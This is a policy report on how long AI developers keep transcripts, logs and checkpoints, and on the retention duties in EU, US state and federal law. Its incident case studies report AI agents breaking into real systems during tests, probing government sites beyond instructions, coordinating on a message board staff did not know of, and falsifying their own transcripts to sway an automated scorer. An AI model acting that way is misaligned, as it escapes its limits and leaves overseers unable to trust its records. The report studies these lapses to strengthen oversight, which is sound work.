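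The transcripts also included the model's written reasoning about what it was doing. In the incident that Anthropic considered most serious, the model eventually recognised in all four runs that its target was real, and carried on. In another incident, a newer model stopped after concluding that its target was real. A log of network traffic could have revealed the break-ins, but probably not this difference. Written reasoning is imperfect evidence because models do not always write down the reasoning that determines their behaviour, but it is still very useful to an investigator.

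Transcripts can show that a score is misleading. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes how government testers at the UK AI Security Institute examined 6,390 transcripts and found that some agents had refused tasks or run into faults with their tools. An agent that fails a hacking task because its software is broken gets the same zero as one that cannot hack, so anyone with only the scores might conclude that the model was safe.

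Testers have much more reason to keep the transcripts behind a published score than those of runs that crashed or used the wrong settings. When a developer uses outside testers, some records may be on a contractor's machines, under the contractor's own deletion rules. Anthropic carried out its review together with Irregular, which was also running its own investigation. A developer on bad terms with its contractor might have found this harder.

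### Use inside the company

Developers use their own models before the public does, often with fewer restrictions and with access to company systems. They will almost certainly keep the code an agent writes, because programmers store every change so they can undo it. Once the code works, they have no similar reason to keep a record of the session, including the alternatives the agent tried and the permissions it asked for.

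Companies monitor some of this activity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the company's monitoring had concentrated on internal use of its most advanced models and on its largest reinforcement learning runs, which it considered the riskiest. The monitoring did not cover all the training and other runs in which models used tools. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports one consequence: before the attack on Hugging Face, agents had worked together for months, leaving notes on a message board that OpenAI's employees did not know existed.

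Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune that keeping close tabs on agents' logs is "101 of agent monitoring". Delangue has a point, but at least part of the failure was that nobody read the records in time. OpenAI had kept many of them, and later gave outside investigators more than a thousand transcripts. A record-keeping rule would not have made anyone read them, though it might have made the later inquiry easier.

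OpenAI's new system examines its models' internal activity as they generate text and passes anything suspicious to automated investigators, which look at the whole sequence of actions. The system also creates records, such as alerts and staff decisions about them. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. Dismissed alerts would help anyone checking whether staff were right to dismiss them, but OpenAI's post does not say how long the company keeps them.

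### Public deployment

Retention periods are easiest to find for public products, because privacy policies have to mention them. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a usage policy violation. That August, it introduced a five-year retention period for consumers who let it train on their conversations.

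OpenAI's usual limit in 2025 was also 30 days, both for logs from its API (the interface through which other companies' software uses its models) and for ChatGPT conversations after users deleted them. Conversations that users did not delete stayed in their accounts. Google deleted activity in its Gemini app after 18 months by default, though users could change this period. It could keep conversations that human reviewers had seen for up to three years. It kept API records for detecting abuse for up to 55 days. Companies revise these terms often, so the figures date quickly.

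These periods suit privacy and the detection of abuse better than the investigation of accidents. Under Anthropic's 2025 terms, for instance, a conversation was kept for two years only if it had been flagged in the first month. That works for violations that a filter can recognise. But *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* cites a study of failures in generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. A person who realises in the third month that an agent gave them ruinous advice may have the only remaining copy of the conversation.

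Under zero data retention, developers don't keep even the first month of records. OpenAI and Anthropic offer such terms to approved customers, who may have good reasons to want them, such as handling medical or legal documents. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* accepts that a full investigation may be impossible in these cases and suggests strict eligibility criteria, which could at least reduce misuse. But a trustworthy customer can still have an accident, and may be using an agent for work where an accident would be serious.

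A court briefly overrode these arrangements in 2025. The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI over copyright, and argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around paywalls might be especially likely to delete their conversations. On 13 May Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to keep output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations users had erased. OpenAI objected that this broke its privacy promises. The order did not affect customers with zero data retention, and OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations ended on 26 September.

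So OpenAI could stop deleting logs on a huge scale at short notice when it had to. But the order could not recover logs that were already deleted, which is the problem investigators usually face when an incident comes to light late.

### What an investigator needs

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* sorts the evidence needed to investigate an incident into activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about tools. The logs should contain everything the model received, including hidden instructions from the developer and web pages it read, along with its reasoning, outputs and actions. Documentation should identify the exact model version and settings, because an investigator may need to run the same system again. Information about tools should cover what the agent asked each tool to do, what the tool returned, any errors, and the tool's state before and after. If an agent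 buys the wrong thing, for example, it helps to know what was already in the shopping basket.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* adds records of company decisions, including who approved a change, which safeguards were in place, and how staff could raise a concern. If an agent deletes a customer's files, the logs may show that it had permission, but an investigator will also want to know who granted that permission and whether anyone objected.

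Much of this evidence disappears quickly. Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank nine kinds by how soon they vanish. The working memory of the chips running the model comes first, and can be overwritten between one request and the next. The context window, the full text available to the model when it responds, comes second and is usually lost with the request unless somebody logs it. Messages between the agent and its tools survive only if someone is already capturing them. Ordinary logs come fifth, and the main question is often whether anyone switched them on. Checkpoints and training data last longest, but usually only the developer has them.

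Whoever first notices a harm may lack the records needed to investigate it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun give a hypothetical case in which a financial firm's AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm has logs and prompts but cannot examine the model, which the developer holds along with its training data. A regulator starts with only the harmful outputs, asks for more, and then learns that the developer has already updated the model.

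Even a full archive can therefore fail if its records aren't linked to one another. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call the necessary link "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped connection between a particular behaviour and the exact model, settings and retrieved documents that produced it. Without it, the regulator can test the current model thoroughly and still learn little about the one that caused the harm.

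Records also need to link an agent to its owner. In September 2026 Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI, reported that agents which appeared to come from OpenAI had tried unsuccessfully to hack into a US Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed this when *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) was published. Outsiders can trace activity to a likely source, but confirming that source generally requires the developer's own logs. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) include traceable identity and auditability among ten principles for managing agents, but a principle does not by itself produce a searchable log.

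### OpenAI's summer and autumn of 2026

The Hugging Face incident led to an unusually open investigation. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's premises studying about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. They praised OpenAI's cooperation, but the records had several gaps, some of which a developer could have prevented with fairly little effort.

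The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, which made it hard to tell which of several hundred agents did something first. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the missing timestamps with the time and computing power available. The investigators estimated them and checked their method against 20 exact timestamps that OpenAI had retrieved.

Most of the transcripts were also missing a small amount of activity, partly because the agents' isolated workspaces had reset during the runs, and some ended early. The investigators estimated that the transcripts captured a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. That is good coverage for understanding the general course of events, but the missing activity may not be a random sample.

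Agents had also tampered with the evidence, deliberately falsifying entries in roughly 7% of the transcripts. All the examples the investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot, but successful tampering might leave no trace in a transcript. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the machines that hosted it. Wijk and colleagues thought it unlikely that agents had materially altered the board, but could not rule it out.

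Earlier discussions of record-keeping mostly concerned forgetful or dishonest companies. Here the agents had a motive to change their own transcripts, because they believed an automated scorer would read them. In October METR argued that developers should treat the tools they use to observe AI systems as critical to security. A log is much more useful if the agent it describes cannot write to the place where the developer stores it.

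The choice of records also affected the inquiry. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out the limits of this set, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, some of which overlapped with the first set. If the investigators had been less persistent, or OpenAI less willing, they would have studied mainly transcripts that already looked suspicious.

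In September, a different model reached the live internet during a training run that OpenAI had designed to work without it. OpenAI stopped the run and paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until 1 October. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the company said its safety case (its argument that the run was safe) had assumed that the model could not get online and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. In its statement, OpenAI blamed a gap in the network controls and did not mention missing records.

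The episode still matters for record-keeping because someone must be able to check the second assumption. The monitor's alerts cover only the attempts it caught, so an investigator has to compare them with a separate source, such as network logs, to find any it missed. In the same week, OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing incidents from the summer in which agents searching government websites had gone beyond their instructions. Such a review depends on how much of the summer's activity is still on file.

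### Reasons to keep less

Storage cost is a weak reason to delete text. A long transcript of 5 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, takes up 20 megabytes at about four bytes per token. If all 141,006 of Anthropic's test runs had been that long, their text would have come to less than 3 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive.

The cost argument against keeping records is much stronger for checkpoints and a model's internal activity. A large model might compute 10,000 numbers in each of 100 layers for every token. At two bytes per number, that is 2 megabytes per token, or half a million times as much as the text. Storing the internal activity for the same 5-million-token transcript would take 10 terabytes. A sensible rule would not require developers to keep all of it.

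Reading the records costs more than storing their text. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. Wijk and colleagues used roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits in their investigation, or about $300 per transcript, though some of the credits went to experiments. They still had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that made mistakes. The best reason to keep records that are too expensive to read in full is probably that an investigator rarely needs to read everything but cannot know in advance which part will matter.

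Privacy is a better reason to delete records. Conversations with chatbots can contain medical problems, business secrets and details about people who never agreed to share them. Customers may choose a product because the developer promises to delete their data, and a developer that quietly kept everything for safety would betray them. Privacy and investigation conflict most in public deployment. The conflict barely arises in many automated tests, where the "user" is a script, so privacy cannot justify deleting the records of those tests.

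Lawsuits give companies a less admirable motive for deleting records. In November 2025 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. Companies that followed the case will have noticed that opponents can demand the records a company stores. The Anthropic case suggests a similar motive for deleting safety records. Anthropic found the break-ins, told the victims and accepted the embarrassment. A developer that had deleted its transcripts after a month would probably have had nothing to announce, and would have looked better, at least in the short run.

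Stored records can also be stolen. Transcripts may reveal security weaknesses, dangerous technical knowledge or a customer's passwords, and a model's raw reasoning is commercially valuable. OpenAI allowed the Hugging Face investigators to publish only thirty verbatim excerpts of such reasoning, citing intellectual property. Theft is a reasonable concern, but it is a better reason to restrict access than to delete records, since developers already guard checkpoints that are worth far more to a thief.

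### What remains unknown

For conversations with the public, an outsider can usually look up a retention period, even if nobody outside can easily confirm that the company follows it. For the earlier stages there is often no published period to look up. The practices that seem to be publicly unknown, at least for most developers, include:

- how long they keep transcripts from reinforcement learning, and what share they keep at all
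- whether they save crashed, cancelled and repeated test runs along with the scored ones
- how many intermediate checkpoints survive after a model's release
- whether agents, or the staff running a test, can alter the logs of their own work
- what outside testers must keep, and who owns it
- how much customer activity falls under zero data retention

Incident reports incidentally reveal some of what developers keep. Anthropic's review implies that in July 2026 the company still had transcripts from April. The review doesn't show whether Anthropic would still have them in April 2027, or whether it had a rule for keeping them or just hadn't deleted them yet.

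## What records does the law already require of AI developers?

No AI law in Europe or the United States appears to have required Anthropic to keep the transcripts in which it discovered the break-ins of 2026. Most legal duties cover documents in which a developer describes its model, its tests or its approach to risk. A developer can describe a test accurately and then delete everything the test produced. Far fewer duties cover evaluation records or raw logs, and the main logging rule, in the European Union's AI Act, will not apply until December 2027.

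The table below covers the EU's AI Act and the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary document that developers can follow to show they comply with part of the Act. It also covers laws from three US states and the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks.

| Provision | What must be kept | Who must keep it | How long | Who may see it | Applies from |
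|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) | Raw logs | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | At least 6 months | National authorities | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 18 | Descriptions and test logs | Providers of high-risk systems | 10 years | National authorities | Same dates |
| AI Act, Article 53 and Annex XI | Descriptions, including test results | Developers of general-purpose models | No fixed period | AI Office, national authorities | 2 August 2025 |
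| Code of Practice, Measure 9.4 | Incident files | Signatories with the most advanced models | At least 5 years | AI Office | August 2025 |
| Code of Practice, Measure 10.1 | Descriptions of models and evaluations | Same signatories | At least 10 years | AI Office | August 2025 |
| New York's RAISE Act, 2025 version | Evaluation records | Large developers | Deployment plus 5 years | Nobody named | Repealed |
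| New York's RAISE Act, 2026 version | Text redacted from published documents | Frontier developers | 5 years | Nobody named | 1 January 2027 |
| California's SB 53 | Text redacted from published documents | Frontier developers | 5 years | Nobody named | 1 January 2026 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Audit reports | Large frontier developers | Deployment plus 5 years | State officials and the public, with redactions | 1 January 2028 |
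| FRONTIER Act | Assessment reports and supporting materials | Very large frontier developers | At least 5 years | Commerce Department, attorney general | Not law |

### European Union

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses credit, to record events automatically throughout their life. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system works in practice, but companies mostly decide which events to record. For remote biometric identification, however, such as searching for a face in a crowd, the logs must show at least when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who checked the result.

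Article 19 requires the provider (the company that develops the system) to keep these logs for at least six months, and Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for the deployer. Both articles cover only logs under the company's control. Data protection law, which bars companies from keeping personal data longer than they need it, takes precedence over both.

Six months would have been long enough to save Anthropic's transcripts, but the logging articles cover high-risk systems in use, not a developer's tests of its own model. They also often don't apply to the company that built the model. Suppose a firm builds hiring software on a model accessed through a developer's API. The firm is the provider and its customer is the deployer, but the model's developer is neither. If the firm's contract specifies zero data retention, the developer can delete its record of every exchange, and an investigator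 has only what the hiring software logged.

Article 18 requires sellers to keep technical documentation for longer, ten years from when the system goes on sale. The documentation is mostly descriptions, but Annex IV of the Act also includes test logs and dated, signed test reports. The seller of the hiring software will therefore have to keep its test logs for ten years, while the developer of the far more capable model inside it has no equally clear duty.

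All of these rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the European Parliament (2026), members adopted the text in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, to allow time for the necessary standards and support measures. The law firm Cooley reports that it took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* states that the delay covers the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, which contain all four articles.

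That delay did not affect the duties on general-purpose models. Since August 2025, Article 53 has required their developers to write technical documentation, keep it up to date and give it to the AI Office on request. Annex XI lists the contents, including the training process, the origin of the data and the computing power used. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, must also describe their evaluation methods, the results and any adversarial testing. Article 53 sets no retention period, although Article 54 requires the EU representative of a non-EU developer to keep a copy of the documentation for ten years.

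The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and further information, evaluate models itself, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Omnibus expanded the AI Office's role in enforcement. Four months is too short to judge how firmly the Commission will use these powers.

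The Code of Practice comes closer to the reasoning behind a safety-data plan. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* warns in its introductory text that information about a serious incident "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" before a developer learns of the incident, so developers should start documenting relevant information beforehand. The experts who led the drafting assumed the chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

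Measure 9.4 requires signatories to keep the information they gather about serious incidents for at least five years. This information could include raw logs, but only those that still exist when the developer starts gathering it. Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep detailed descriptions of the model, its safeguards and its evaluations for at least ten years after release.

The Code requires signatories to send the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office may ask for more later, which gives signatories some reason to keep the rest. Five samples can show what a test was like, but if break-ins occurred at the same rate as Anthropic's, the samples would have only a 0.02% chance of including one.

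### New York's test-record clause

New York came close to requiring much better evaluation records, and seems to have borrowed the idea from California. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to record their safety tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and to keep those records for as long as the model was available plus five years.

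The New York State Senate's *RAISE act* (2025) contained almost the same clause. It covered companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. Before deploying such a model, a company had to record information on the tests and results used in its risk assessments, with "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure". It had to keep this information and its full safety protocol for as long as the model was deployed, plus five years. Deployment included most use inside the company, so the duty would have applied before staff could put a new model to work.

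The penalties were up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. They applied to the whole section of the Act that contained the clause, so a company could have been fined for missing test records alone.

The clause would still have left gaps. In the invented case of the coding agent, the developer reported interference in 3 of 460 runs and left out 40 that had crashed. The clause would have required it to keep the tasks, settings, scoring method and results. But the developer could have argued that the clause did not cover the transcripts, because another tester could repeat the procedure without them, or the crashed runs, because it had not used them in its assessment.

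Engineers would probably have kept the test code and scores for a while anyway, so the main effect of the requirement would have been to make the developer keep them for years after its engineers had lost interest in them.

Repeating a test is also a poor substitute for reading the original transcripts when the behaviour is rare. If the agent really interferes in 3 of every 460 runs, a second set of 460 has about a 5% chance of showing no interference. At the rate of Anthropic's break-ins, a second set of that size would have about a 2% chance of including at least one. The outside tester would also need the same model, but the clause did not require the company to keep old versions or let anyone use them.

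The Act also gave no one a specific right to see the test records. The attorney general and the state's homeland security division could demand the safety protocol, but the attorney general would presumably have needed a subpoena or a lawsuit to get the test records. Even with these faults, the clause imposed a much more specific duty to keep evaluation records than anything now in the three states' laws.

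Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after legislators agreed to amend it the following year. The amending bill, which reached the Assembly on 6 January, repealed the entire article and replaced it (New York State Assembly, 2026). *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a summary of the enacted version (Senate bill S8828) by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as moving New York closer to California's newer law, SB 53. The amendments reduced the maximum penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and delayed enforcement until January 2027.

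The test-record clause disappeared with the old article. The new law's opening findings cover disclosure and incident reporting, but they do not mention test records or give a reason for the change. The simplest explanation is that legislators started from California's SB 53, which has no such clause. If so, New York may have dropped the clause without deciding that it was too burdensome.

The replacement has one retention rule, which applies when a developer redacts part of a document it has to publish. The developer must describe and justify the redaction and keep the redacted information for five years. This gives developers a slight incentive to be vague, because they don't have to keep details about their tests that they never wrote into the document.

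Enforcement is doubtful even for this narrow duty, because the law doesn't list a penalty for failing to keep redacted information. It allows penalties when a large developer fails to publish or transmit a required document, makes a false statement, fails to report an incident, or fails to follow its own frontier AI framework.

### California and Illinois

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026 and has the same five-year rule for redacted information. According to Morrison Foerster, California and New York also require identical frontier AI frameworks, documents in which developers explain how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework and follow it. New York's law lists ten topics for the framework, from cybersecurity to the use of outside assessors, but record-keeping is not one of them.

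The incident reports are also short descriptions. In New York, a report states the date, why the incident qualifies, briefly what happened, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. The law doesn't require the developer to attach logs or to stop deleting them while officials read the report.

American companies have a general duty to preserve evidence once they can reasonably foresee a lawsuit. This duty helps after a known accident but does little for incidents the developer has not yet noticed, as in Anthropic's case.

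Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that Illinois's SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, also requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law's framework requirements and examines its internal controls. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result.

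The developer must keep the unredacted audit report while the model is deployed and for five years afterward, the same period as in New York's repealed clause. But this rule doesn't require the developer to keep the records behind the auditor's conclusions. If a developer deletes its test transcripts after 30 days, an auditor who comes once a year will find roughly a twelfth of that year's transcripts.

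Illinois also requires developers to make the summaries in their transparency reports machine-readable, to help outsiders verify claims about a model. This makes it easier to compare different developers' claims, but to verify a claim about a past test, an outsider would need the test's records or a chance to repeat it.

### The FRONTIER Act

A federal law could replace much of this. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. His office describes it as a uniform national standard for transparency, auditing and reporting that would prevent a patchwork of state rules.

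LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party and, as of early September, no action since the House had referred the bill to two committees. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the sponsors, wanted a committee to work on the text that month and to add language on containing AI systems after the Hugging Face incident. Even the eleven AI bills that had cleared committee had not reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

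The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has separate retention duties for three groups of companies:

- All frontier developers would have to keep information they redact from published reports for at least five years. They would also have to send the unredacted version to the Commerce Department.
- Large frontier developers would have to keep their annual audit reports for as long as a model is deployed plus five years. The bill defines these as companies with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years.
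- Very large frontier developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending, would have to keep unredacted assessment reports and "materials supporting the report" for at least five years.

The duty on very large developers comes closest to New York's dropped clause, and in some ways goes further. Each would have to hire an independent verification organisation, licensed by the Commerce Department, to assess its handling of catastrophic risk at least every six months. The verifier would have access to unredacted records and would also have to keep the supporting materials, which federal officials could see on request. Because the company and the verifier would keep separate archives, neither could easily suppress an unfavourable document.

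But the bill doesn't define "materials supporting the report". A transcript that the verifier read and relied on would presumably count, but thousands that nobody opened might not. This matters because the first selection of transcripts can be narrow, as OpenAI's was for the Hugging Face investigators. A company could then keep everything a report relied on and still lose the evidence that the report was incomplete.

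The Commerce Department could also order a further assessment to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. This would be much easier if the original transcripts and model version still existed, but the bill does not clearly ensure that developers will have kept them.

The bill's penalties also have an odd gap. Violating the transparency section, which contains the rules on redactions and audit reports, could cost a developer up to $1 million a day. For the verification section, the bill lists the subsections whose violation brings a penalty, and the list omits subsections (l), on record-keeping, and (n), on officials' access to supporting materials. The omission could be a drafting error, because the list does include subsection (k), which lets state attorneys general sign up to receive reports and imposes no duty on developers. The attorney general could still ask a court to order compliance,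 but the records might be gone by then.

To get a licence under the bill, a verifier would have to submit a plan setting out its methods, measurements and staff qualifications. The verifier would lose the licence if the plan were materially misleading, or if it departed from the plan in a way that seriously impaired its work. No comparable rule would require a developer to state in advance which transcripts it will have ready for the verifier.

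The bill would also bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. A state law that only required developers to keep test records might survive, since it would involve no disclosure, audit or incident report. A law that required developers to publish a plan or file it with a state agency probably would not, though a court would have to settle both questions.

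### The gaps a plan could fill

In the European Union, a safety-data plan would add most at the training and testing stages of general-purpose models. It could specify how long a developer keeps transcripts, whether crashed runs count as part of an evaluation, and which old model versions remain available. The Commission can amend Annex XI as the technology changes, so it might be able to require such a plan without a new law. For high-risk systems, a plan would be more likely to duplicate existing duties, although it could specify which events to log where Article 12 leaves that choice to the company.

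New York's new AI office, within the Department of Financial Services, may consider additional reporting or publication requirements, including on information after an incident and on "sharing plans and protocols". It could perhaps use this power to require a short plan from each developer. Whether it could also decide how long developers must keep records is less clear, because the provision refers to reporting and publication.

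A developer can already make its promises about keeping records legally binding by putting them in its frontier AI framework. New York can penalise a large developer that doesn't follow its own framework, so deleting transcripts earlier than promised could be a violation even though the law sets no retention period for them. But a developer that promises nothing risks no such penalty, so a voluntary approach would appeal mostly to companies that already keep good records. To reach the others, the state would need to require frameworks to cover record-keeping.

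California's framework has the same gap, but the state would probably need new legislation to add the topic. In Illinois, a plan would be especially useful to auditors, who could check a developer's archive against the retention period it promised. Without a stated period, an auditor who finds that last spring's transcripts are missing may have no violation to report. The first audits are due in 2028, so a plan would need to be in place during 2027 to cover most of the first year audited.

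At the federal level, the FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Department 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks. The department could add to the bill's list of topics, so it could probably require developers to retain records. That requirement would need to be in place before an evaluation begins, because a verifier who arrives six months later can only ask for records that still exist. The bill has no penalty for failing to keep records, and Congress would have to add one by inserting one letter into a list in the bill.

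## Could the requirement be attached to public money?

NSF required scientists who wanted its grants to write data management plans, and it needed no new law to do so. Attaching a record-keeping requirement to public money for AI developers would also avoid the delays and dropped clauses of legislation, but it would bind only the developers who take the money. The companies that train the most capable models receive very little public money compared with what they earn and raise.

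### How a grant condition works

A grant recipient accepts the funder's terms in exchange for money, and a scientist who dislikes the terms can choose not to apply. NSF's simplest sanction is to return without review any proposal that lacks a data management plan.

After the award, the plan binds the grantee. Even under the old two-page rule, NSF's *FAQ* on public access told investigators that they had to manage their data according to the plan. Federal regulations give every agency the same remedies when a grantee breaks the terms. According to eCFR's *Remedies for noncompliance*, the agency can first impose extra conditions. If those cannot fix the problem, it may:

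- withhold payments until the grantee takes corrective action
- refuse to cover the costs of the activity concerned
- suspend or end the award
- start proceedings to bar the grantee from federal funding
- refuse further money for the project or programme

On paper, NSF can use all of these powers to enforce a data plan. Goldman's *What happens if I do not comply with the NIH policy* describes similar powers at NIH, which can add special terms to an award, end it, or count a breach against later applications.

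There seems to be no public record of NSF using any of these remedies because a scientist ignored a data plan. The closest case is a trial that Norton (2023) described to researchers at the University of Massachusetts Lowell, in which three NSF divisions planned to stop cash payments on grants whose annual reports were at least 60 days overdue. Late reports also hold up a scientist's other pending proposals, according to WashU's *NSF Project Reporting and Monitoring Guidelines*.

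NSF has been tougher on other matters. JD Supra, a legal news site, reported that the agency had suspended 18 awards, apparently over researchers' foreign ties. It also reported that Ohio State University paid the government $875,689 to settle a Justice Department allegation that a researcher funded by the Army, NASA and NSF had not disclosed money from a foreign government. The settlement was under the False Claims Act, which penalises people who get federal money through false statements, so in theory a deliberately false promise in a data plan could lead to a similar claim.

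The difference probably exists because data plans are hard to check. A computer can detect a late report, but a funder often doesn't know what data a project should have produced. GAO's *Federal Research*, a 2019 review of 19 agencies by Congress's auditors, found that some agencies could not measure compliance because they did not know how many publications or datasets to expect. Eleven of the outside stakeholders GAO interviewed thought agencies generally checked only that a plan existed. NSF officials put compliance at nearly 100% for publications, which their system deposited automatically when grantees reported them, but that figure did not cover data.

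### How much public money frontier developers receive

OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). That is more than NSF's annual budget of about $9 billion. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue for the same quarter was $16.8 billion. At that rate, the two companies together would take in about $107 billion a year. The US government invested an estimated $195.7 billion in all research and development in fiscal 2024, according to GAO's *Federal Research* (2026).

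Sales may not keep growing at this pace, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) describes two months without growth at OpenAI. But both companies can draw on investors. OpenAI reportedly raised another $11 billion in November (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*), and Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in October. An ordinary NSF grant is worth a few hundred thousand dollars a year, so neither company would accept an unwelcome rule to get one.

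They do receive other kinds of public support. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $200 million every 26 hours. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic offered federal agencies a year's use of their products for $1, so they evidently wanted the government as a customer for reasons other than the fee.

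The Energy Department works with several developers on AI for science at its national laboratories. It has also chosen four of its own sites for AI data centres and power plants, and many states exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax. Land and power are probably the most promising kinds of support to attach the requirement to, because developers are short of both. But the support often goes directly to the data centre's owner, not the developer that rents it. States also compete for these projects, so a state that attached a condition might lose the project to a neighbour.

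### Research grants

Grants reach many organisations, though rarely the ones that train frontier models. In fiscal 2023, NSF made about 11,000 competitive awards to nearly 2,000 colleges, universities and other recipients. Grant terms can also change quickly. NSF rewrote its data rules in a January 2026 notice that took effect the day it was issued.

The best argument for starting with grants is that academic and non-profit safety researchers could test the format before anyone imposes it on companies. They run many of the same kinds of test as developers, often on the developers' own models, and produce the same kinds of evaluation record. Within a year or two, a funder could find out whether researchers understand the questions, what the storage costs, and whether they take "all runs" to include crashed ones. It could also require the plan from some grantees a year before others and inspect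 what each group had kept, a comparison nobody made for NSF's original rule.

The requirement might lead to a wider norm. Journals and conferences could ask for the same records, and students could take the habit of keeping them to jobs at AI companies. Developers would find it harder to call a plan unworkable if a non-profit with four employees had been filing one for years.

Grant conditions can reach beyond the funded project. An institution that takes NIH money for research with recombinant DNA must follow NIH's safety guidelines in all such research, including work that NIH does not fund. A similar term could require any organisation with a federal AI grant to file a plan for all its AI development. Universities would find such a grant hard to refuse, but a frontier developer would decline it.

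The main objection is that the burden would fall on the people whose systems pose the least risk. A university group studying a small model would have to fill in the form, but a company running thousands of agents would not. The trial would also miss some of the hardest problems, because few university groups have customers with zero data retention or agents that falsify their own transcripts. Norms also do not seem to spread very reliably from universities to companies. Many researchers at AI companies trained at universities where data management plans have been routine since 2011, yet there is no sign that the companies have adopted anything similar.

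These objections are good reasons not to rely on grants alone, but they don't rule out a pilot. A funder could make the pilot fairer by limiting it to projects that test frontier models or build agents. It could also pay for the storage, since NSF already lets applicants budget for the cost of carrying out their plans. NSF's engineering directorate already asks grantees to state in their final reports which data they will retain after the award ends, so the pilot would need only a more specific version of that question.

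### Government purchasing

A government can also set terms as a customer. In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, told federal agencies what to require when they buy large language models. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), also known as M-26-04, implements an executive order against "woke" AI, so it is mainly about whether models are truthful and politically neutral. Agencies must request four things from each vendor:

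- an acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which summarises such things as training, risks and test scores
- guides or other resources for users
- a way for users to report outputs that break the two principles

For some uses, agencies may also ask about training, the model's standing instructions, and the methods and results of bias tests.

The memo does not mention logs, transcripts or retention periods. It also tells agencies to avoid, where practicable, making vendors disclose sensitive technical data. A vendor could meet every requirement and still delete the records behind its test results. Hickok (2026) criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

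The memo is more useful as an example of how to impose a requirement quickly. It applied to new solicitations immediately and gave agencies three months to update their purchasing policies. Under the memo, agencies should also label the requirements as material to payment, so that they can end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a breach. OMB could probably require a safety-data plan in the same way. Agencies would then have to enforce it, because the Supreme Court held in 2016 that continued government payment despite a known breach is strong evidence that the broken term was not material.

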